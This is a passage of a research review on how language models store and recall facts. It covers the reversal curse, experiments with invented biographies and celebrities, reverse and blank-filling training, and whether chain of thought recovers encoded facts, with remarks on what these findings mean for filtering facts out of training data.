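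Some of the evidence comes from chains of thought. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and asked for a name, the recalled fact still had a name as its subject 71% to 97% of the time. When asked about real celebrities before fine-tuning, the same models began with the name in more than 90% of cases, although they could all identify these celebrities from the descriptions alone.

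In one example of this failure, a model's training data stated 30 times that Hawthorne was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Asked to choose the composer from four names, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the work, then chose Pendleton.

Counting subjects is only a rough way to find out where recall starts, because English sentences about people mostly begin with the person. Lin and colleagues checked Wikipedia sentences that mention a name and found that the name was the subject of 77% of them. They think this pattern in the training text is probably the source of the bias, but it also means that a model might use the description to find the name and still write the name first, as English speakers do. A second analysis is less open to this doubt because it does not depend on how the model phrases anything. It estimated how strongly each part of the question affected the choice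 of option, and in the middle and later layers of the network the names had more effect than the descriptions.

The accuracy of the answers given after written recall fits the account less neatly:

- On name-first facts, when the question asked for the description, three of the four models rose to 96% or more. They could write out the sentence they had learned and then match it to an option.
- On name-first facts, when the question asked for the name, accuracy fell from 65–72% to 33–60%. The models had to write one name before recalling anything about it, which probably forced them to commit themselves before they had compared all four.
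- On description-first facts, when the question asked for the name, accuracy rose from 25–29% to 28–48%. Some of the models evidently recovered part of what they had learned.

The bias toward starting from a name looks real, but it doesn't predict accuracy very well from one model to the next. If it were the whole problem, the models with the strongest bias should have done worst on the description-first facts. LLaMA2-13B began with a name in 89% of its answers to questions about these facts and scored 44%, while LLaMA2-7B did so in 71% and scored 42%.

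The failure persisted when Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. Separately, they added practice questions about other celebrities, but these helped only with the celebrities they covered. Using extremely long names, with about as many tokens as the descriptions, did not change the overall pattern, so short names are not the cause.

### Is it only co-occurrence?

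The 78% may not reflect any understanding of the fact. "Daphne Barrington" and "*A Journey Through Time*" occurred together in 30 training sentences, and none of the other three names occurred with that title. A model could answer correctly by choosing the name that appeared most often near the title in training, without having learned that Barrington directed anything.

Lin and colleagues reply that the description-first facts rule out co-occurrence as a full explanation. Hawthorne's name occurred with *Abyssal Melodies* just as often as Barrington's did with her work, so a model that relied on co-occurrence should have done equally well on both. The probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured support this reply. A model that chose among four names only by how well each fitted the description would have to give the right name about eleven times the probability of each other name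 to be correct 78% of the time. GPT-3, trained on the same kind of name-first sentences, gave the right name no higher probability than a wrong one when it had only the description. Whatever the chat models use in multiple choice seems to become available only when the names are in the context.

This rules out the idea that co-occurrence creates a symmetrical link, in which either half of a fact prompts recall of the other. A one-way association from name to description is still possible, and it would explain both the success on name-first facts and the failure on description-first ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can comprehend that the person and the description are the same. The results don't establish this, since a model could also pass by starting from each of the four names and checking which one it associates with the description in the question.

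*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) gives separate evidence that fine-tuning can teach an association without teaching the fact. After training on narrative text that stated each new fact in ten different wordings, models assigned higher probability to the true statements than to comparable false ones, but about the same probability to a statement and its negation. Models trained on text that only implied the connection, without putting the two associated words together, did distinguish a statement from its negation. A tester could run a similar check on the invented celebrities by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the statement that Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* and the statement that she did not. If training had taught the model only an association, the two probabilities would be about equal.

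### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 are a few points less accurate on reversed questions about well-documented facts than on direct ones, whereas earlier models failed almost completely. Calderon and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5, without thinking, answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had encoded. Thinking narrowed the gap to two points. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which matches Lin and colleagues' result for name-first facts.

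Much of the improvement may come from the training data. A large training set is likely to state a well-known fact in both orders, in which case a model can answer the reversed question without reversing anything. When researchers control the order, models fail again. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on the invented celebrities in the ordinary way, and its accuracy on reversals was still close to zero. Changing the training can raise accuracy. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) brought a model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50%. The controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that the cause is word order, not difficulty with inverse relations such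 as parent and child.

### A reversed fact is not an absent one

The reversal curse differs from what happens when a developer filters the training data, although in both cases the model has to produce a statement that no training document contains in that form. In the reversal curse, the model has been trained on a sentence such as "Hedda Brunvoll composed *Winter Ferries*", which contains everything needed to answer who composed *Winter Ferries*. A working filter would have deleted that sentence.

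LLaMA3-8B could pick out Barrington in the multiple-choice test because training had taught it to recall her work from her name. If a filter had removed every sentence connecting the two, and nothing else implied the connection, the model would have scored about 25% by guessing among the four names. Its success is evidence that options can bring out a fact the model has read, but not that options, or anything else, can supply a fact it hasn't read.

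These failures can also make a model look ignorant of facts it was trained on. A tester could wrongly conclude that a filter had removed celebrities' names from LLaMA3-8B's training data by asking only open questions about the name-first celebrities, or only multiple-choice questions about the description-first ones. Testing whether a model is ignorant of a fact therefore requires questions in both directions and both formats.

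The reversal curse also doesn't show that models can't work out facts absent from their training data. Reversal needs only one premise, but the model has to recall a sentence backwards, while a longer inference can run forwards at every step. In the Brunvoll example, one page gives the date and place of her symphony's first performance, and another names the one new work played there that evening. A model can go from the symphony to the date and from the date to the title, following the order of both pages. If the second page instead began with the title, and stated that *Winter Ferries* was the one new work played that evening, the logic would be the same, but the model would have to recall that sentence backwards for the last step.

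## When can a stored fact be drawn out by a new question?

A model can answer a new question about a stored fact if training has linked the fact to something the question mentions, usually the name of a person or thing. In the reversal-curse experiments, each fact about an invented celebrity appeared in 30 wordings, and the models mostly answered questions that followed the order of the training text. When a text appears in only one wording, a model can memorize it almost perfectly and still fail simple questions about it.

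### Memorized biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and worked in the city of the employer's headquarters. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing the template for each sentence from about 50 options. According to one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

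The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same six questions about the other half. The training data included those people's biographies but no questions about them, so the answers had to come from the biographies.

The main model had 124 million weights and went through the training text 540 times. The text contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. The model could predict the first token of each attribute in a biography with more than 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning could make its answers about the first half of the people nearly perfect, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which came straight after the name in every biography. A model with 682 million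 weights, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the rest of the training the same:

| Biographies in the pretraining text | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
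| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Extra training can't explain the improvement, because the training runs were equally long. A model given five biographies per person was trained on each one about a fifth as often as a model given only one.

### What leads the model to the employer

To find out what had changed inside the models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict all six attributes from the network's activity just before each one appeared in the biography.

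In the model with one biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2% at the early points, compared with 1.5% for always naming the most common employer. Its score jumped to almost 100% just before the employer's name. The model had evidently learned something closer to "the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta" than "Anya works for Meta". That is enough to predict the next token of the biography, so the model can keep the training penalty low without linking the employer to her name. But a question about her employer contains only her name, without her birth date or university.

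With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe identified the employer 99.9% of the time before the text had mentioned any attribute. Shuffling makes the earlier sentences an unreliable guide to what comes next, while the name always comes first. In another test, the researchers gave each model only a name and probed for the attributes. The models whose probes did well were also the ones that answered questions well after fine-tuning.

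These results make it less clear what it means for a model to encode a fact. The model trained on one biography per person could complete nearly every attribute in the original text, which is Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding, but it could answer hardly any ordinary questions about those attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li asked only open questions, so we don't know whether this model could have picked Anya's employer from a list.

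A model can learn to answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording if it has seen similar facts in several. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions only about them. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the model apparently needed other biographies to learn to store attributes under names. Including questions about half of the people in pretraining also helped. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person, but question-and-answer entries made up 80% of its training examples, far more than in ordinary training text.

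### Larger models

The models in these experiments were tiny and trained almost entirely on biographies. A model trained on the web has seen text about many people in many wordings, which should help it in the same way as the celebrity biographies helped these models.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested eight pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They taught the models pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token that stood for a relation. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", for example, [X] meant that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. After 20 passes through 100 facts for each of five relations, a model with 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about them. They then fine-tuned it once on 50 facts per relation, all phrased in the same ordinary way, and accuracy on the remaining facts reached 76%.

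So a new question can sometimes draw out a fact learned by rote. However, the training strings in this experiment gave the model only the name and [X] from which to predict the answer, whereas a model learning Anya's employer could also use earlier sentences.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on real facts. The model answered 7.4% of 3,449 obscure questions correctly, although the answers are in Wikipedia articles that were almost certainly in its pretraining data. Further training on the relevant articles raised this to 15.9%. Training instead on paraphrases of the articles raised it to 25.7%, and training on generated questions and answers raised it to 47.9%. The best single method, at 66.3%, was to let a model devise its own ways of studying each article, such as linking facts together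 or quizzing itself. Combining this method with the paraphrases and the generated questions gave 66.7%. Both scores are close to the 65.9% that the original model reached with the article in its context.

Some of this gain may come from practice on the test questions themselves, since a model that writes many questions about an article will probably write some that are on the test. For the 66.3% result, the researchers also told the model what kind of test to prepare for, but the method still gave 63.3% without that information. The paraphrases are a better test of the effect of wording, and they added about 10 points over repetition.

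The largest test so far used Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights (*Kimi K2*, 2025). *Work Agents* (2026) reports that, early in the model's training, the developers compared ten repetitions of the original text with ten rephrasings, each read once. On SimpleQA, the quiz from which Lin, Berges and colleagues took their questions, the model scored 28.9% with the rephrasings and 23.8% with the repetitions. Varied wording still helps at this scale, but far less than in the biographies. One likely reason is that ordinary training text already states many facts in several ways.

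### Doing something with the fact

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it. In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li used models trained on the five reworded and shuffled biographies. These models could give nearly every birth date and 98% of fields of study, so any failures would come from what they had to do with the facts. The researchers again fine-tuned the models on questions about some people and tested them on others.

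The simplest task was retrieval. The models could usually give two attributes in one answer, but if the biographies listed attributes in a fixed order, the order of the answer mattered. When the employer always came before the city of work, a model did well if it named the employer first and badly if it had to begin with the city. Some models could also give a full birth date but not the year alone. The year always followed the month and day in the training text, and these models had to write the month and day before they could produce the year.

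For classification, the models had to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. For comparison, they had to say which of two people was born in a later month, or which had the "luckier" field of study, according to arbitrary scores from 0 to 99 that the researchers gave to 100 fields. Some training examples included a hint, meaning that the answer began by stating the relevant attributes. These are the results after training on questions about 50,000 people:

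| Task | Guessing | No hints in training or testing | Hints in training only | Hints in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Whose field is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| By how many points? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

When asked whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month, a model that uses hints first writes "October", a fact it can already produce from her name. With "October" in the context, the model only has to learn which of the twelve months count as even, a rule that is the same for everybody. Without a hint, it has to get from the name to the month and from the month to "yes" while computing a single token.

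After training on 10,000 people, the model was right 94.2% of the time with hints and 75.9% without. Its hints were correct 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and guessed after a wrong one, its accuracy would be

91.0% + ½ × 9.0% = 95.5%

which is close to what the researchers measured. Nearly all the remaining errors thus came from recalling the month, and almost none from deciding whether it was even.

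Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that classification and comparison need a chain of thought in both training and use. This is too strong for the birth month, where the model reached 95.3% without one, though it needed thousands of examples to learn a rule about twelve words. The conclusion fits the 100 fields of study much better. In a larger version of the experiment, training on 2.5 million people barely raised accuracy above chance. The third column of results also shows that training with written steps did little for a model that then had to answer without them. These small models needed examples of intermediate steps in training because they had never seen any, whereas a modern chat model has already seen many.

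The difficulty is specific to facts stored in the weights. Without writing out the sum, GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its context added up to an even number. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it in 2023 which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1950 was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time, although it could state their birth dates 99% of the time. For those born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy fell to 52.3%. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that it had seen fewer examples from that decade, but dates within one decade are also closer together, so a rough idea of when somebody lived would help less. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed in similar ways in May 2024. Tests of newer models that think before they answer come later, with the evidence on recall.

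### Finding a person from a date

The fourth task, inverse search, asks for a name instead of an attribute, as in "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" Accuracy stayed near zero however the question was worded. The models failed even when a question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Adding the questions to pretraining didn't help, and neither did using models about five times larger or biographies of five million people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name.

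Writing something down first doesn't help here because the question about the date contains no name, whereas the question about an even month contains Anya's name, which leads to "October". To write the sentence that helps, the model would already need the answer, as with Daphne Barrington. A model could write out names one by one and recall each birth date until one matched, but this would be practical only for a small group, such as the twelve people who have walked on the Moon, and not for 100,000 strangers.

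Numbered passages can help a model recall a text backwards. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, it could produce the previous verse by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses on the web, so the model had learned to get from the text to the number and from the number to the text.

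Wu and colleagues had slightly more success with a pretrained model. After it had memorized who was whose mother, they fine-tuned it on reversed questions about some of the pairs, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to 26%. With the original fact in its context, it scored 100%.

### Adding a model's own inferences to its training data

Since models draw inferences so much better from their context, a developer can have a model draw inferences in context before training, then train it on them. Lampinen and Chaudhry tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Their main experiment used 110 real categories and the relations between them, but replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The documents stated that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. Lampinen and Chaudhry then tested whether the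 model assigned a higher probability to "gruds are rony" than to false statements made from the same vocabulary.

Putting the documents in context again worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the gap was largest on Berglund's invented celebrities. With the whole training set in context, the model nearly always ranked the right name above three others. After fine-tuning it almost never did, scoring below chance because it gave higher ranks to names that had come at the end of training sentences.

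To remedy this, the researchers prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set along with one document, and asked it to write down everything that followed from that document given the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original text and these additions. This brought the score on the celebrity reversals close to the in-context score, and on the invented categories it often beat having the documents in context. The model still did poorly on categories for which the documents gave only the parent category, even though everything in the test followed from that one fact.

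Splitting documents into single sentences made the additions work better. The researchers suggest that a model learns less from a statement if the preceding text already makes it likely, which is how the model with one biography per person came to ignore Anya's name.

These experiments tested two sizes of one model, mostly on invented words, and did not include newer models that reason before answering. Active Reading applies a similar method to real documents, but its quiz mainly covers facts stated in the articles. On questions about company accounts, some of which require reasoning, the best model trained this way scored 26.8%, while the original model scored 44.4% when given the documents in its context. Generated study material therefore seems to help more with recall than with drawing conclusions that nobody has written down.

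A fact missing from the training data is no longer missing once a model has inferred it and the developer has added the model's output to that data. For example, the two pages about the Bergen concert still imply the title of Hedda Brunvoll's symphony after a filter has removed every statement of it. A model with both pages in its context can infer the title and write it down. If the developer adds that sentence to the training data, a later model can learn the title directly, without connecting the two pages itself.

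A developer who wants to keep a model from learning a derivable fact therefore has to filter the generated text as well as the original. It also matters which model generates the text, because one that learned the title before the filter existed could write it from memory, even if no clue to it remained. A model without the title or any clue to it could only make up a title, and training on that text would teach the next model a false fact.

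## Does a network use different parts to recognize and to produce a concept?

The models in the last two sections could often use a fact in one direction but not in the other. One possible reason is that a network uses one set of features to read about a concept and another to write about it. Features are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognizable, such as a person or a place. In a 2026 online discussion of data filtering, a commenter suspected that the features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly not interchangeable with those that lead the model to produce it. A model would then have particular difficulty inventing something through a chain of thought if the whole pattern were missing on the output side.

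The commenter offered this as a conjecture, without an experiment, but it makes predictions that researchers can check:

- If researchers amplify a feature that responds to a concept, the model usually won't start writing about that concept.
- Training that shows a model a concept, but never makes the model produce it, teaches recognition only.
- A model with only the reading half gains much more from seeing the concept in its context than from reasoning at length.

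Most of the relevant evidence comes from attempts to explain and cure the reversal curse.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Hedda Brunvoll composed *Winter Ferries*". When the model reaches "composed", training raises the probability of "Winter" as the next token. The model also has to predict "Hedda", but it does so before the title has appeared. The sentence therefore trains the model to produce the title from the name, but not the name from the title.

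In principle, the first kind of training could still improve the second kind of answer. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that it doesn't in a model simple enough to analyse. The model reads one token x and predicts one token y. Each token has a fixed vector, or list of numbers, and the score for y after x is

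score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

where Θ is the grid of weights that training adjusts. A higher score means a more probable output. In the simplest case, each vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so Θ works as a table with a row for every input and a column for every output. Training on Brunvoll followed by *Winter Ferries* raises the number in Brunvoll's row and the title's column. A question about who composed *Winter Ferries* uses the title's row and Brunvoll's column, which is a different cell. With 1,000 tokens and a table of zeros at the start, the probability of the title after the name can rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% while the probability of the name after the title stays at 0.1%.

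Zhu and colleagues gave their model many other pairs in both orders, from which it might have learned that the relation is reversible, and withheld the reversed version of only one pair. With random vectors in place of the table, they showed that, with high probability,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Here L is the training penalty, L_rev is the penalty on the withheld reversal, and t is the training time. If the vectors are long enough, ε can be as close to zero as one likes. If ε is 0.01 and L falls to a thousandth of its starting value, L_rev is still at least 93% of its starting value. Under some simplifying assumptions, Zhu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in one-layer transformers, which are small versions of the network behind nearly all language models. Their analysis also implies that a model trained separately to go from A to B and from B to C will have difficulty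 going straight from A to C, although it can get there by writing B first.

Forcing the table to be symmetrical would fix the problem in this toy model, but it would be a bad rule for language. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained symmetrically on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability. The probability of a name A and a title B occurring together can be split, or factorized, in two ways:

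P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

A perfect model of the text would give the same result either way, but next-token training on name-first sentences teaches only the left-hand side. The right-hand side follows from it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has learned about 1,000 composers, all equally likely, and gives *Winter Ferries* a probability of 50% after Brunvoll's name and 0.01% after each of the others. The probability that Brunvoll composed it is then

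0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.0001) ≈ 83%

The weights thus contain enough information to answer the question, but this calculation takes 1,000 forward questions, one for each composer. A model that generates an answer directly skips this calculation and uses whatever it has learned about the text that follows the title. The multiple-choice tests by Lin and colleagues offer only four names, so four forward questions are enough.

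Kitouni and colleagues report that using larger models, reversing tokens and training in a simple way on text in both directions did not reliably solve the problem. Training objectives that favour no order of prediction reduced it considerably.

These two explanations support the conjecture less than one might expect. In the model that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a token has the same vector whether the model reads it or predicts it, yet the reversal curse still appears. One-way connections are therefore enough to make a network fail at reversal, even if it has no separate features for input and output.

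### One entity, two internal representations

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes an explanation much closer to the conjecture. Earlier research suggests that a language model combines the tokens of a name into a single representation in its lower layers, and prepares the name it is about to write in its upper layers. Wang and Sun suspect that the network fails to bind these together, so that the Brunvoll in its input and the Brunvoll it might name are, in effect, two different people. A human who reads that Paris hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics and, separately, that Paris was the centre of the French Revolution connects both facts to the same city.

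The researchers first tested models without using names for entities. Each entity in their invented world had a single trainable vector, and the model answered by choosing among these vectors. The world had six relations, each with an inverse. For one group of entities, the training data gave every fact in both directions. For a second group, it gave each fact in one direction, and the researchers tested the other. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always ranks the right entity first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. With 2,500 entities in the first group, models of four depths scored between 0.81 and 0.89. With 100,000, they scored between 0.86 and 0.98. These are each model's best scores during a long training run, so they slightly overstate performance, but the models still did well.

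Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach even a one-layer transformer to reverse facts. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhu and colleagues, probably because they kept the tokens' vectors fixed, whereas Wang and Sun let training change them.

The difficulty returned when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname. They then trained the model to predict the internal vector it forms when it reads the name, rather than the name's next token. The predicted vector had to be closer to that vector than to those of other entities in the same training batch. Models trained this way could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction.

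This is the best evidence in the work on reversal for the conjecture, because the change makes the form in which the model predicts an entity match the form in which it reads one. However, the researchers had to specify where in the network an entity would be represented, and nobody knows this so exactly for a large model trained on ordinary text. Accuracy also fell in deeper networks and when more entities shared a first name or surname.

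Wang and Sun attribute these losses to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Let α and β be the patterns of activity that two names produce in one layer, and let g_a and g_b be the directions in which the training penalty rises for the two entities' representations. One step of training then changes the first representation by

−η × (‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b)

where η is the size of the step. The second term is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap. If Hedda Brunvoll shares a first name with Hedda Lund, a lesson about Lund slightly alters what the network has stored about Brunvoll. Entanglement has nothing to do with the split between reading and writing, so the split can't be the whole explanation even in Wang and Sun's own account.

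Most large language models use one set of weights to turn a single token into a vector when they read it, and another to score that token as a possible output. Wang and Sun note that when developers add a new token to a model's vocabulary, they need dedicated training data to link the two. Filtering training data rarely creates this problem, because the names of dangerous ideas, like those of symphonies, are mostly made of common words. A model that has never read about *Winter Ferries* can still write "Winter" and "Ferries".

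### What the cures have in common

If next-token training causes the reversal curse, changing the training task should remove it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a blank using the text on both sides. When the blank covers a name at the start of a sentence, the model has to produce that name from the description after it.

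The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on text about Berglund's invented celebrities that always put the name before the description, then gave the models the description and asked for the name. After next-token training, both models scored 0%. After training to fill in blanks, the model with 2 billion parameters scored 88% and the one with 10 billion scored 74%. A similar method raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama models by about 70 percentage points. Llama still processed and generated text from left to right during the test, so generating text in that order does not in itself prevent reversal.

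Another cure leaves the training task alone and changes the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text together with a backwards copy of it. They used the invented biographies from *Physics of Language Models*, which always begin with the person's name, and asked for the name given all six facts about the person:

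| Extra training text | Full name correct | Surname alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Biographies with the words in reverse order | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| The same, but with names kept in their normal order | 99.0% | 0.3% |

A model that can write "Anya Briar Forger" 99% of the time can't give "Forger" on its own, because in its training text the facts were followed by "Anya", and "Forger" came only after "Anya Briar". When the word order of the text was reversed, "Forger" came first after the facts, and the model could give the surname but not the full name. If the models had a general output feature for this person that any sufficient description could activate, the first word requested should matter much less. They appear to have learned something narrower than a concept, tied to one sequence of tokens.

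None of the reversed texts helped when the question gave only a birth date. In a backwards biography the name comes after all six facts, so the model linked the name to the whole set rather than to the birth date alone. Models trained on a single biography per person failed to find Anya's employer for the same reason.

The gains were also much smaller on real-world facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then gave them the name of a celebrity's parent and asked them to name the celebrity. The best reverse-trained model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation.

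Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the part of these cures that makes them work. Some of their models learned by filling in blanks. Others were ordinary left-to-right models that read a sentence with words blanked out and then had to write the complete sentence. The researchers call Barrington the source in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". With random blanks, the blank-filling models reversed 86.4% of the facts about celebrities and the left-to-right models 45.0%. When the researchers allowed blanks anywhere except over the source, both scores fell to zero, as they did on two sets of more abstract facts.

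Even without blanks over the source, the left-to-right models had to write "Daphne Barrington" in the complete sentence, but they could copy the name from the version they had just read. Copying it was not enough; training had to make the models produce it from the other half of the fact. This result fits the conjecture's second prediction, that seeing a concept doesn't teach a model to produce it, and extends that prediction to copying.

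In one set of abstract facts, practice at producing the source was not enough for the blank-filling models to do well reliably. The blanks also had to cover the other entity some of the time.

The same set of facts also counts against a literal reading of the conjecture. It covered 1,000 entities and 20 relations, which makes 40,000 statements when each fact appears in both directions. The researchers withheld the reversed versions of only 200 facts, so the model had almost certainly learned to produce each missing entity in answer to other questions. Yet after ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on the withheld statements was near zero. The model had the output pattern it needed to name the entity, but that particular question did not trigger it.

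Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the cured models had merged the two directions into one fact. They recorded the network's activity just before it answered the forward question and just before it answered the reversed one, and the two patterns were far apart. Given the difference between two patterns, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reversal or from that fact and a different one. The different facts were unrelated in the left-to-right models and about the same entity in the blank-filling models. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

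One would expect some distance anyway, because the network is about to write "*A Journey Through Time*" in one case and "Daphne Barrington" in the other. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier could detect only simple, linear relationships. Even if the network has a separate entry for each direction of a fact, this would not establish the conjecture that it uses different parts to read and write a concept, because using either entry involves both reading one entity and writing the other.

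### Measuring features from both ends

In the reversal experiments, researchers infer the role of features from a model's answers or its overall activity. A sparse autoencoder can isolate individual features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Rathi and Radford used these patterns to label the tokens their filter should target.

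For each feature, a tester can collect the passages that activate it and judge whether they share a subject. The tester can also amplify the feature while the model writes and check whether that subject appears in the text. If the conjecture is right, few features will score well on both tests.

Such a result would show that reading and writing features differ, but not that a model has trouble getting from one to the other. A network turns a representation of the text so far into a prediction, so we should expect its early and late layers to do different work. A model that reads "the capital of France" and writes "Paris" has gone from reading features to writing features. To test the conjecture's claim about invention, researchers would have to find a concept with working input features and no output features, then check whether the model could produce it by reasoning.

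Features that mark a name as known or unknown would need to be considered separately. Such a feature might be active for Brunvoll and inactive for a composer the model had never read about, and amplifying it might make the model answer a question instead of responding "I don't know". The feature would then affect both recognition and output, but it would contain nothing about her symphony. It could work normally in a model that can't produce any facts about her.

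Reversal tests give the conjecture's third prediction some support. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models failed completely on Berglund's celebrities, even with several attempts at each question. Models that reasoned first got some of them right, and models that had the facts in their context did best. The conjecture predicts this order, but so does Zhu and colleagues' account, in which reasoning can help with a reversal only if it happens to bring up the name some other way. Because reasoning sometimes worked, the results rule out the strongest version of that account, in which a model could never reach an answer that training had not linked to the question.

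None of these experiments involved a concept that a filter had removed. A working filter that deletes whole documents would keep the model from learning either to read about a concept or to produce it, since next-token training teaches both from the same sentences. The conjecture describes a model that can read about a concept but has no pattern for producing it. This would be more likely to arise if a filter left the words in the text but the model was not trained to predict them.

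## Can chain of thought recover a fact the model cannot state directly?

A chain of thought often recovers a fact a model has stored but cannot state directly, even when the question requires no reasoning. It helps much less with facts the model shows no sign of having stored. The clearest evidence for both comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia.

### Stored facts and known facts

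Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts, each connecting two things mentioned in the opening of a Wikipedia page. For instance, one fact from the page on the Scottish band Love and Money is that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions, following instructions to avoid guessable answers.

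Each fact has ten questions. Two test whether a model has encoded the fact. One gives the passage up to "along with bassist" for the model to continue, and the other gives much the same passage and asks for the bassist's name. Four open questions, without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask which bassist helped form Love and Money, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. In each pair, one question is close to the page's wording and the other is in everyday language. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the open questions.

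The models answered each question eight times. The researchers then calculated the share of right answers, ignoring evasive or only partly correct replies:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model has encoded a fact if g(q) is above one half for at least one of the two passage questions. It knows the fact only if g(q) is above one half for all four open questions. The researchers tested knowledge both with and without thinking, but they tested encoding only without thinking.

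Together, these tests sort facts into five groups, which Calderon and colleagues call knowledge profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for two leading models of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, and for two smaller ones.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
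| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. Without thinking, 26% and 34% of all the facts were encoded but not known. Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily get better at stating them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%. The share that were encoded but not known, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%.

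The label "not known" includes facts the model can recall in only one direction, such as when it can name the band's bassist but not the bassist's band. In the larger models, only 15–30% of the failures were in both directions, and 40–50% were on the reversed questions alone. In multiple choice, though, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones.

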